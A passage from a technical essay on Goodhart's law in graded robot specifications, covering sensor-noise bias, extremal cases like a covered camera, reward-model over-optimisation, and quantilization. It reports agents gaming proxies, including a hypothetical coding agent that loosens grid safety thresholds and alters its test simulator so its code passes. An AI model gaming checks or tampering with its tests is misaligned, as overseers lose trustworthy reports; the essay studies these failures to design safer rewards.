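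Majka and El-Mhamdi (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, 2025) named the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal. In the benign case, the correlation fades but the goal still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "strong" for any negative correlation among the top scorers, so their power-law example is strong by their definition but weak by the later one. The table uses the later names.

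| Goal | Error | Average goal value under ever stricter selection | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of the goal | Rises without limit | Benign |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Levels off below 1 | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then returns to 0.5 | Weak |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, larger when the goal value is low | Falls to 0, its minimum | Strong |

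If the goal has a heavier tail than an independent error, the proxy remains a good guide, because a very high score then most likely reflects a very good behaviour.

A high overall correlation gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Training a policy usually amounts to much stricter selection than that.

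In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined which kind of tail the scores of real reward models have. Reward models are neural networks trained to score a language model's answers. The scores of 16,000 generated texts looked approximately normal, though a test on random text was less clear. Kwa et al. take the roughly normal scores as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but doubt that the errors are independent of the goal. As far as these studies show, nobody has published a comparable measurement for the predicates of a robot's specification, so the benign case remains an assumption there.

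### When the error depends on the goal

Dependence does little damage if everything is normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, with a covariance of c between goal and error, the shrinkage factor becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With the same variances as before, a covariance of 0.25 lowers the factor from 0.8 to 0.71, so a score of 4 predicts a goal value of about 2.9. A covariance of −0.25 raises the factor to 1. Stricter selection keeps improving the goal as long as the numerator, which is the covariance between proxy and goal, is positive.

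Outside the normal case, dependence between the error and the goal can remove that assurance even when the error averages zero at every goal value. Kwa and colleagues describe a normally distributed goal with variance 1. The proxy is exact for unusually good or bad behaviours, but for ordinary ones, with goal values between −1 and 1, it has a normal error with variance 4. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary behaviours with large positive errors, because excellent behaviours are rarer than large errors. They give the limiting goal value as 0, but it is actually 1, since ordinary behaviours with goal values nearest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given high score. With either limit, the goal stops improving even though the error is unbiased and has light tails.

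The result can be much worse when the error has heavy tails. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the largest errors occur where the goal value is near zero, so selecting for high scores selects for bad behaviour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an error that has the same average and variance at every goal value but a heavier tail for worse behaviours. With this error, the expected goal value falls without limit as selection for high scores gets stronger.

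They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the program, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, while the setting the proxy ranked highest scored 986. The example is artificial, but it shows how one wrong assumption in a proxy's formula can cause the largest errors where the proxy is highest.

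### The error inside each predicate

The semantics of a graded specification defines how to combine the values of its predicates, but those values can still be wrong. For example, to evaluate "distance to the shelf is below 0.2 m", a robot has to estimate the distance with a sensor. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that methods for learning reward machines assume perfect detection of the events the machines refer to, which robot sensors seldom achieve.

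The rules for robustness limit how far such errors can spread. In *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, Renganathan (2026) proves a bound that is simple for predicates comparing a distance with a threshold. If no reading in a run is wrong by more than some amount, the score of the whole formula is wrong by at most that amount, because the smallest or largest of several numbers can't change by more than the largest change in any one of them. Errors can add up in a sum over many steps, where 200 errors of 0.1 m in the same direction make the total wrong by 20 m.

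But the bound depends on the worst error in the run, which tends to be larger in longer runs, whereas independent errors in a sum mostly cancel out. A formula can therefore be more sensitive to ordinary sensor noise than a hand-written reward, depending on which operators it contains.

### Why "eventually" rewards lucky readings

Suppose the delivery robot's specification contains the clause "eventually, distance to shelf < 0.2", and the robot hovers 0.4 m from the shelf for all 200 steps of a run. The true margin is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 at every step, so the robot never satisfies the clause. Suppose also that the distance sensor has an independent, normally distributed error at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m.

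"Eventually" takes the largest measured margin, and so picks out the most favourable error in the run. The largest of 200 independent normal errors averages about 2.75 standard deviations, or 0.275 m here. The average score is therefore

−0.2 + 0.275 = +0.075,

and the robot appears to succeed. Any one reading has only a 2.3% chance of placing it inside the zone, but the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is 99%.

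Averaging over more training runs doesn't remove this error, because the average only gets closer to +0.075, which is the wrong number. A hand-written reward based on the robot's average distance over the run would do much better, because its error would have a standard deviation of only about 0.007 m. Even a reward of one point for every step inside the zone would give the hovering robot about 5 points out of 200.

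The score for "always" is the smallest measured margin, so it includes the least favourable error. If the robot stays exactly 1.2 m from a person for 200 steps, its true margin on the clause "always, distance to nearest person > 1" is 0.2. The least favourable of the 200 errors lowers the measured score by 0.275 on average, to −0.075, so a safe run looks like a violation. The robot would have to stay another 7.5 cm away to raise its average score to zero. The extra distance is usually harmless, but it could keep the robot out of a narrow corridor.

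The directions of these biases don't depend on the noise being normal or independent. "Eventually" uses the largest measured margin, which is at least as high as the measurement at the truly best moment. So if the error at each moment averages zero, "eventually" can't underestimate on average, and by the same argument "always" can't overestimate on average. "Or" behaves like "eventually", and "and" behaves like "always". The product rule in fuzzy logic has neither bias if the errors in the degrees of truth are independent and average zero.

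The designer can often avoid the problem by choosing a different formula. The delivery robot's original clause was "eventually always", whose score is the margin at the last moment. The hovering robot would correctly average −0.2 on it and look successful in only 2.3% of runs. A clause requiring five consecutive readings inside the zone would wrongly count the robot as successful in about one run in a million. Both formulas deal with noise that changes from step to step, but the five-reading clause fails completely if a badly calibrated sensor reads 0.3 m too low throughout.

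### Errors that repeat

Real perception errors often persist. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes a simulated mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite. The robot estimates a 0.3 probability of finding gold in one square. One of the methods tested treats every dig as independent evidence, so after k digs in that square the robot's estimated probability of having gold is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The correct probability stays at 0.3 because the square yields gold either every time or never.

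Robots using this method kept digging in the same square, which raised their estimate without producing any more gold. In another task, a cleaning robot often stayed in the entrance hall without entering the kitchen, while its estimated probability that the kitchen was clean kept rising. In both tasks, a method that estimated progress from the whole history, and so could allow for linked errors, performed about as well as one with perfect information.

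These experiments show that exact rules for combining events can turn modest uncertainty into near certainty, and that a trained policy may then act on it. They don't show an optimiser exploiting a reward directly, because Li, Chen and colleagues trained the robots on the true reward and gave them the faulty estimate only as information. If a designer used the estimate itself as the score, digging repeatedly in the same square would raise the score.

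### When discounting high scores works

Defenders of graded specifications can reply that this loss is often mild. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four mechanisms, because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice on average. A later post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that this mechanism isn't really Goodhart's law, because the error comes from an imperfect measure that has not become any worse by being a target.

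For independent normal errors of equal size, the reply is right. A designer can multiply every score by 0.8 to get an accurate expectation, and the same policy still comes first, as it should. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found a similar pattern in simulated experiments where a manager adopts whichever option performed best. Choosing by the uncorrected results led to the smallest loss from picking the wrong option. Corrections mainly helped predict how well the winner would perform later, and no correction was best in every setting.

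Discounting scores for noise improves the choice when the designer knows that some scores are noisier than others. Suppose policy A scores 4 with an error variance of 0.25, and policy B scores 4.5 with an error variance of 1. If the goal variance is 1, their expected goal values are 3.2 and 2.25, so A is the better choice despite its lower score.

A fixed discount is less useful for "eventually". Subtracting 0.275 correctly lowers the hovering robot's score to −0.2. But another robot might come within 0.05 m of the shelf for a single step and spend the rest of the run far away. Only the reading from that step has a real chance of being the highest, so the measured score averages about 0.15, which is already correct. The discount would lower it to −0.125 and count a success as a failure. The right correction depends on how long the robot stays near the threshold, which the policy controls.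 In a run of 10,000 steps, the largest error averages about 0.385 m, so hovering would score about 0.185, more than reaching the shelf, and subtracting the same amount from both scores wouldn't change that ranking.

A second sensor with independent errors solves this particular problem. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests optimising with one proxy and estimating the true value with another. For the robot, the designer could use the first sensor to find the best moment in the run and score the run by the second sensor's reading at that moment. The hovering robot would then score −0.2 on average, however long the run.

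The designer can also require a safety margin larger than the likely measurement error. With the sensor above, the chance that any of 200 readings is wrong by more than 0.4 m is only about 1.3%. If the designer requires a score above 0.4 on the clause about people, an unsafe run has at most that chance of passing. The shelf clause can't have such a margin because its true value never exceeds 0.2.

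All of these corrections require the designer to know how large the errors are for the policies that training will favour. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) argues that average accuracy is not enough. In its example, a predictive model is very accurate on past data but biased in a region the data rarely cover, and an optimiser that maximises the model's predictions chooses that region. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore evaluates a chosen policy on outcomes the optimiser has not seen. For the delivery robot, that would mean checking with a tape measure where it stopped. If a glass door makes both of its distance sensors read 0.1 m, neither the second sensor nor a discount estimated in ordinary corridors will reveal that the robot has learned to park in front of the door.

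## What happens when optimisation leaves the range in which the degrees were set?

The glass door example shows how training can lead a robot to the one place where its sensors fail. Any part of a specification can fail in the same way. Designers set thresholds and membership functions for ordinary situations, but an optimiser may find its highest scores in situations nobody considered, a problem known as extremal Goodhart.

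### From ordinary cases to extreme ones

The argument has four steps:

1. A designer sets each curve and threshold from ordinary cases. For "gentle speed", colleagues might watch the robot pass at speeds between 0.3 and 2 m/s and judge each pass.
2. The formula also returns a value in every other case. The curve gives a degree for a speed of zero, and the clause about people gives a margin for any reading the sensor can produce. The number looks the same whether or not the case resembles those the designer considered.
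3. Training compares a great many behaviours and favours those with the highest scores. If some unusual behaviour scores higher than every ordinary one, a thorough enough search will find it.
4. The designer's reasons for trusting the score came from ordinary cases, so they don't apply to that behaviour.

Unusual behaviour may still be good, as when a robot discovers an empty service corridor. The argument also applies to hand-written rewards, which return a number everywhere. It casts doubt on the idea that a stated meaning protects a score from this problem.

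*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. An estimate between known points is usually roughly right, but one far beyond them can be wrong by any amount. The survey adds that weak optimisation may give no warning, because it never reaches the cases where the proxy fails. If the delivery robot passes a week of trials, the designer has learned only that the score works for the behaviour the robot had acquired by then.

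### Why a precise curve does not settle an unforeseen case

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most concepts we apply to the world have what he called open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be an object to which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether it applies. Waismann imagined finding a cat in the next room, stroking it until it purred, and later seeing it grow gigantic. People could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, and nothing in their earlier use of "cat" would make either answer wrong.

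Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but Shapiro and Roberts note that people can agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 m. More exact rules don't remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will come from. Waismann's example was gold. Chemists could identify it by its spectrum, but they might still find a substance that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation.

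A membership function deals with vagueness, since the curve for "gentle speed" determines how borderline speeds are scored. It doesn't settle every case to which the concept might be applied. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture can appear when something people took for granted turns out to be false. The word "mother" was clear while the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child, and became less clear when technology separated the two roles. Similarly, people who call a speed gentle take for granted that the robot is going somewhere. If it stands in a doorway all day, the curve still returns 1, though people may disagree about whether its speed is gentle or whether the question even makes sense.

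When such a case turns up, people can decide whether the word applies, give it two senses, or coin new words. A designer can likewise add a clause to the specification, but only after noticing the case, and training may have reached it before then.

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret Waismann's idea. Ogleznev (2023), in *Friedrich Waismann’s Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, argues that openness belongs to the nature of concepts and doesn't come only from unforeseen conditions. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. That distinction matters here because some failures outside the ordinary range have nothing to do with meaning. If a robot can't detect someone standing beside it, the predicate still has a settled answer, but the robot calculates its score from a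 wrong one.

### A covered camera and a robot that never moves

Suppose the delivery robot detects people with a camera, and its software reports a clearance of 30 m, the limit of the camera's range, whenever it detects nobody. At the start of a run, a sharp turn pulls a sheet of packing paper over the lens. The software then reports 30 m throughout, so the clause "always, distance to nearest person > 1" has a margin of 29, even if the robot brushes past three people. A careful run with a clear lens might have a margin of 0.4.

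Renganathan's bound on the effect of sensor errors still holds, but it is useless here because the worst error is almost 30 m. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the similar example of a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor. They rejected the assumption that observed and true rewards differ only slightly everywhere, because all their examples violate it.

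A robot that never moves has a degree of 1 on "always gentle speed", while one that makes the delivery but briefly reaches 0.8 m/s gets 0.7. If the designer joins this clause to a delivery clause with a minimum, standing still earns nothing, because the goods never arrive. But Adalat and Belardinelli's system adds up weighted degrees, so standing still can score higher than delivering. With a weight of 4 on gentleness and 2 on delivery, the motionless robot scores 4, while one that delivers the goods but briefly reaches 1.2 m/s scores 4 × 0.3 + 2 = 3.2.

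Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two kinds of extremal Goodhart, and the two robots illustrate them. The motionless robot is a case of model insufficiency, in which the proxy was always incomplete but the missing part was too small to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that people's comfort follows the rule

goal = degree of gentleness − 0.01 × minutes spent blocking the way.

In ordinary runs, the robot blocks the way for at most two minutes, so ignoring the second term changes the result by no more than 0.02. If it blocks a doorway for eight hours (480 minutes), the same rule gives a goal value of 1 − 4.8 = −3.8.

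The covered camera is a change in regime, in which the relation between proxy and goal changes. The reading follows the true distance when the lens is clear but is unrelated to it when the lens is covered. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to its design limit and reads too low beyond it. If the robot learned to pull paper over its lens because this raises the reading, the case would also count as causal Goodhart.

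The difference affects what a designer can do beforehand. By measuring ordinary runs very precisely, the designer could detect the small effect of blocking the way and add a term for it. But ordinary runs with a clear lens, however many there were, would not show what the software reports when the lens is covered.

### What happens as agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how agents trained on flawed rewards behave as optimisation gets stronger. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood-sugar control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. With four of those five, it fell abruptly because the larger networks had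 found a qualitatively different strategy.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway kept their speed while the waiting car made no progress.

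The Riverraid experiment produced a result much like the motionless robot. One proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. More capable agents generally flew better and also did well on the true reward, the game score. But some agents exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, where it can survive without shooting.

In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even for fully trained agents, so a positive correlation did not prevent exploitation. The exception was the merging car's average-speed proxy, which was negatively correlated with the true reward and is therefore a weak example of a good proxy that fails when optimised harder. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept both illness and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward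 included a political penalty for acting before the public saw many infections.

Pan and colleagues also tested programs that try to detect such failures by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, every program scored below 60% on at least one task.

The study's proxies were all hand-written, so it doesn't show whether formulas would have done better. In the traffic example, though, the mistake was in choosing what to measure. A specification such as "always, average speed > 20 m/s" would contain the same mistake, and stopping the merging car would raise the specification's margin.

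### Why the goal can rise and then fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in small artificial environments where they could calculate a policy's true value. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as the goal and used mixtures of the two as proxies, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the goal value rose and later fell in 19.3% of experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure doesn't estimate how often the pattern occurs with rewards that people write.

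Their explanation is geometric. As in Skalse and colleagues' proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. A reward is a direction, and a policy's value rises as its point moves in that direction.

In an invented example with two coordinates, x and y, training starts at (0, 0). The goal is x, the proxy is x + y, and the environment allows only policies with 2x + y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 3.

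| Stage of training | Point | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the first boundary | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Reaches the highest proxy value | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |

Training first raises x and y equally, since this increases the proxy fastest. The policy reaches the boundary at (1, 1). From there, the proxy can rise only if the policy moves along the boundary, gaining two units of y for each unit of x it loses, and this brings the goal back down to 0. The formulas for the proxy and the goal stay the same throughout, but the goal falls because the environment no longer allows x and y to increase together.

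Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop training. The designer estimates θ, the largest possible angle between the directions of the proxy and the goal. Training continues only while each unit of distance the policy moves raises the proxy by at least sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, θ is 45° and the vector (1, 1) has length 1.41, so the threshold is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. On the way to the boundary, the proxy gains 1.41 per unit. Along the boundary, it gains 1 over a distance of 2.24, or 0.45 per unit, so training stops at (1, 1), just before the goal starts to fall.

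In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the goal value, but it also gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In the example, if the goal had been y instead of x, it would also have been at 45° to the proxy, but further training would have raised it from 1 to 3. The designer doesn't know whether the true goal is x or y, so the rule has to stop in both cases and forgo that gain.

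A graded specification doesn't supply the angle, which depends on the intended goal as well as the score. If the designer's estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The stopping rule avoids this problem only if someone can put a reliable upper bound on the angle.

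### Evidence and theory from more capable systems

Language models trained on learned evaluators can fail in a similar way. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores correlate with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features decide the score. A membership function set from ordinary cases has a similar weakness, although a designer can draw the curve and see where those cases end.

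*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. The features kept increasing until the answers reached the model's length limit. Because the two rewards were almost uncorrelated throughout, the experiment shows how far an optimiser can raise a proxy score, but not how a good proxy breaks down.

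Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general argument covering any fixed objective that scores outcomes, including one that people write in code. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and has an objective that counts power cuts. Most cuts come from protective shutdowns when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator that tests its code so that the code still passes. A designer could forbid each trick after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible ones to list in advance.

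They also prove that if an extremely capable agent maximises an objective and still performs acceptably, the objective must contain at least K / p bits of information about the goal. Here p is the highest probability that the agent could bring about any single outcome, and K grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The designer has to identify many acceptable outcomes because most of them will turn out to be impossible to bring about. If K is 2.3 bits and p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, whereas the delivery robot's formula fits into about a thousand.

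The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes with equal values, but the groups must still be unrelated. Defenders of formulas have good reason to dispute this assumption. A formula such as "Always, distance to nearest person > 1" is useful because it covers countless outcomes, including many its author never imagined. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this kind of generalisation will solve the problem, but they leave most forms of it to later work.

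### What a ceiling on the degrees removes

Defenders of graded specifications can also reply that degrees need not grow without limit. Fuzzy degrees already stop at 1, and a designer can cap margins too. If the cap for the clause about people is 0.5, a clearance of 1.5 m scores the same as one of 30 m.

Once a score reaches its ceiling, pushing the variable further earns no more reward. The robot gains nothing by moving to an empty part of the building once it is 1.5 m from everyone, and covering the camera yields 0.5 instead of 29. The ceiling also limits the damage from the rare, very large errors that matter most in the theorems on heavy tails, since no error can raise a score above it.

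But the robot with the covered camera still reaches the ceiling, where it ties with a careful robot that stays 1.5 m from everyone. In a crowded building where careful robots manage only 1.2 m, they score 0.2 and the robot with the covered camera beats them. Everitt and colleagues' results show that a ceiling may achieve little by itself. All rewards in their theory lie between 0 and 1, and the faulty shower gives exactly 1. In the worst case, agents that maximise observed reward lose nearly all the true reward they could have had, and so do agents that try to allow for corrupted rewards.

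A ceiling also doesn't determine which of the top-scoring plans the robot will follow. Suppose 1,000 plans reach the ceiling and 900 of them are acceptable. A robot that chooses among them at random makes an acceptable choice 90% of the time. But suppose it chooses the plan that uses the least energy. The careful plans involve waiting and detours, while in some of the 100 bad plans the robot covers its camera and drives straight through a crowd. If one of those bad plans uses the least energy, the robot chooses it every time. The 90% figure doesn't apply here because a plan's energy use is related to whether it is acceptable.

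A ceiling also does not stop the robot from going to extremes to make success more certain. A careful plan might reach the ceiling in only 95 runs out of 100, because someone occasionally steps out of a doorway. Blocking the doorway with a trolley first might raise that to 99. Training maximises the average score, so it favours the plan that blocks the doorway.

### The minimum as a partial ceiling

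The delivery robot's original formula already limits the reward for a false reading, because a minimum can't exceed its smallest part. Suppose the robot stops 0.05 m from the shelf, which gives the shelf clause a margin of 0.15. The table compares the formula with the earlier hand-written reward, −(distance to shelf) + 0.5 × clearance.

| True smallest clearance | Robustness, clear lens | Robustness, covered lens | Hand-written reward, clear lens | Hand-written reward, covered lens |
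|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 14.95 |
| 1.05 m | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.475 | 14.95 |
| 0.7 m | −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 14.95 |

The hand-written reward gives more than 14 extra points for a covered lens in every row. The formula gives at most 0.45 extra, and none when the robot keeps well away from people. The smaller bonus is an advantage, especially if covering the lens takes effort or training is too weak to find small gains. But the formula gives the largest bonus for a covered lens when the robot has broken the rule about people, which is when the clause matters most.

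The protection works only if the fault leaves another clause with a low margin. If the specification only required the robot to stay more than 1 m from people and more than 1 m from vehicles, and one camera detected both, a covered lens would give both clauses a margin of 29, so the minimum would also be 29.

### Satisficing and quantilization

A designer can also keep the score and change how the agent chooses among high-scoring plans. A satisficing agent takes the first plan it finds that reaches a set threshold, so its choice depends on the order in which it considers them. If it examines the 1,000 plans in random order, it makes an acceptable choice 90% of the time. If it starts with the plan that uses the least energy, it stops at the same bad plan as the robot that minimised energy.

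A threshold can also apply to an average. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that meet average targets on several criteria without maximising any of them. Such targets remove the pressure towards extremes, but the choice of criteria still matters, because a robot can average 1.5 m of clearance by passing half the people at 2.5 m and the other half at 0.5 m.

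The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) presents Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution that the designer trusts as a whole, made up of possible behaviours and their probabilities. For the delivery robot, this could be a record of runs in which people steered it. The quantilizer keeps the top-scoring fraction f of the distribution and picks a behaviour from it at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

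A quantilizer can make no behaviour more than 1/f times as likely as it was in the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* states this guarantee in terms of error. If the score's average error over the base distribution is below c, the quantilizer overestimates its chosen behaviour by at most c/f on average. Suppose packing paper covered the lens in one of 10,000 recorded runs, and that run has the highest score.

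| Fraction kept | Probability that the quantilizer picks the covered-lens run |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 100% |

A smaller fraction gives higher scores, so a designer may be tempted to keep reducing it. *Embedded Agency* warns that performance may seem to improve as the risk grows, until the system suddenly fails.

Ceilings make quantilization safer because they create ties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a quantilizer that divides the probability among behaviours tied at the cut-off in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose the quantilizer keeps the top 1%, and 40% of the recorded runs reach the ceiling, including the run with the covered lens, which has a base probability of 0.0001. No run scores above the ceiling, so the quantilizer picks from all the tied runs. The probability of a covered lens is then 0.0001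 / 0.4 = 0.025%, compared with 1% when the score has no ceiling. Keeping a smaller top fraction doesn't raise this probability. The ceiling keeps the false reading from standing out, and the quantilizer keeps a preference such as low energy use from deciding among the tied runs.

Everitt and colleagues prove a guarantee for a related agent, which explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states have corrupted rewards, the best threshold is 0.968. The proof assumes that high rewards are common enough for at least 3.2% of states to pass. At most about one in 32 of these is therefore corrupted, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. It loses at most about 0.06 compared with an agent that knows the true rewards.

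This works less well when the agent chooses among whole policies. Everitt and colleagues point out that many policies may get high rewards from the same corrupted state. If all the top-scoring plans start with the sharp turn that pulls paper over the lens, choosing among them at random offers no protection. They define a more general agent that picks from policies that earn rewards in different states, but say it is unsuitable for practical use.

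Weaker optimisation also has drawbacks. *Embedded Agency* notes that the designer must find a base distribution to trust and estimate its average error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, says that limiting the amount of optimisation probably isn't worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's planning even where the score is accurate. It describes shorter planning horizons as another option, and reports that training on short-term results, combined with an overseer's approval, can prevent multi-step exploits.

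Marklund and colleagues are more optimistic about moderate optimisation. They consider an agent that pays a penalty for departing from harmless default policies, and suppose that some of these defaults are better than others. They prove that, however little information about the goal a designer can convey, some objective combined with some level of optimisation will do better than the defaults. They call this Goldilocks' law. The designer can't use it to work out how much optimisation is right, and still needs a source of harmless defaults. People can steer the delivery robot through a few thousand runs to provide them, but they can't do this for a task that nobody yet knows how to do.

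## What exploits does the arithmetic of degrees create?

A graded specification can reward the wrong behaviour even if every sensor is exact and every predicate means what the designer intends. The designer chooses which runs are acceptable, but once numbers replace true and false, the arithmetic also determines how the acceptable runs rank against one another and how many good runs make up for a bad one. Some of the resulting faults are exploits, because the highest-scoring policy breaks the specification or serves the goal worse than another policy would. Others leave the best policy unchanged but make it harder to find in training.

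### Units act as hidden coefficients

Suppose the delivery robot finishes a run with a margin of 0.1 m on the shelf clause and 0.05 m on the clause about clearance from people. The run's score is the smaller margin, 0.05. If the software records clearance from people in centimetres, that margin becomes 5, and the score rises to the shelf margin of 0.1.

Changing a unit multiplies a margin by a positive number, so it never turns a violation into a success. But it can change which successful run scores highest:

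| Run | Shelf margin | Clearance margin | Score, all in metres | Score, clearance in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes close to people | 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gives people more room | 0.08 m | 0.20 m | 0.08 | 0.08 |

When clearance is measured in centimetres, an optimiser gives up 15 cm of space around people to park 2 cm closer to the shelf. This exploit is mild because the run satisfies the formula with or without this trade.

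The designer can measure both distances in metres, but distances, speeds and angles have no common unit. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) warns that robustness lacks a direct physical meaning when "or" takes the larger of two quantities in different units. In Li and colleagues' toaster task, the gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, while a few centimetres decided whether the arm had reached the slot. They rescaled the gripper's clauses by hand, warning that an agent might otherwise put all its effort into one sub-task, and left automatic normalisation to later work.

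Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. They studied falsification, the search for inputs that make a system violate its specification. One of their formulas requires a car to go faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment, the score is the larger of 4,000 − engine speed and car speed − 20. The first number can be in the thousands and the second only in the tens, so one easily hides the other. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour makes this worse. Replacing the maximum and minimum with addition and multiplication doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the clauses separate, and an algorithm chooses which one to try to violate next based on the progress made on each, measured relative to its own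 scale. With this method, changing the units made almost no difference. But it doesn't produce the single score needed to train a policy.

A simpler remedy is to divide each margin by its possible range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a car that must either stay below a speed of 50 or at some point run its engine above 2,700 rpm. If its speed peaks at 5 and its engine at 1,000 rpm, the margins are 45 and −1,700, and the robustness is 45. The speed margin can never exceed 50, so 45 is 90% of the largest margin possible on that clause, though it looks small next to engine margins that can reach 2,100.

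The designer still has to choose the ranges. The delivery robot's shelf margin can't exceed 0.2 m, and its clearance margin can't exceed 29 m because its camera sees 30 m. If the designer divides by these limits, 1 cm of margin at the shelf counts as much as 1.45 m of clearance. The clearance clause then sets the minimum in nearly every successful run, and the robot scores higher by waiting for the corridor to empty than by parking accurately. Dividing clearance by 0.5 m would avoid this, but choosing that figure is a judgement about how much spare room is worth having, much like choosing a weight.

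Signal rescaling makes such judgements explicit. In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch (2023) apply a function to the whole score or to chosen clauses. The function must keep zero at zero and preserve every sign. One of their examples, meant as a strong penalty, leaves positive scores unchanged and cubes negative ones. It turns −2 into −8, but it also turns −0.1 into −0.001, so a robot that measures in metres would get a weaker penalty for coming 10 cm too close to someone. To emphasise speed limits, they therefore use a cube root for small violations and a cube for large ones.

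Preserving the sign of each score doesn't ensure that the trained agent satisfies the specification. Qian and Mitsch trained simulated cars to drive fast within speed limits, and in one set-up they deliberately encouraged the unusual habit of reaching each posted speed by the end of its zone. The agent with rescaled speed terms sped up towards 80 km/h at the end of one zone and broke the specification on entering the next, where the limit was 40. Two agents trained in the same set-up without this rescaling committed no violations.

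### A minimum hides progress

Suppose early in training the robot stops 3 m from the shelf and passes people at 0.6 m. Its margins are −2.8 and −0.4, so it scores −2.8. If it then learns to stay 1.5 m from people, the second margin rises to 0.5 but the score is still −2.8. The reward doesn't reinforce the improvement, so the robot may lose it.

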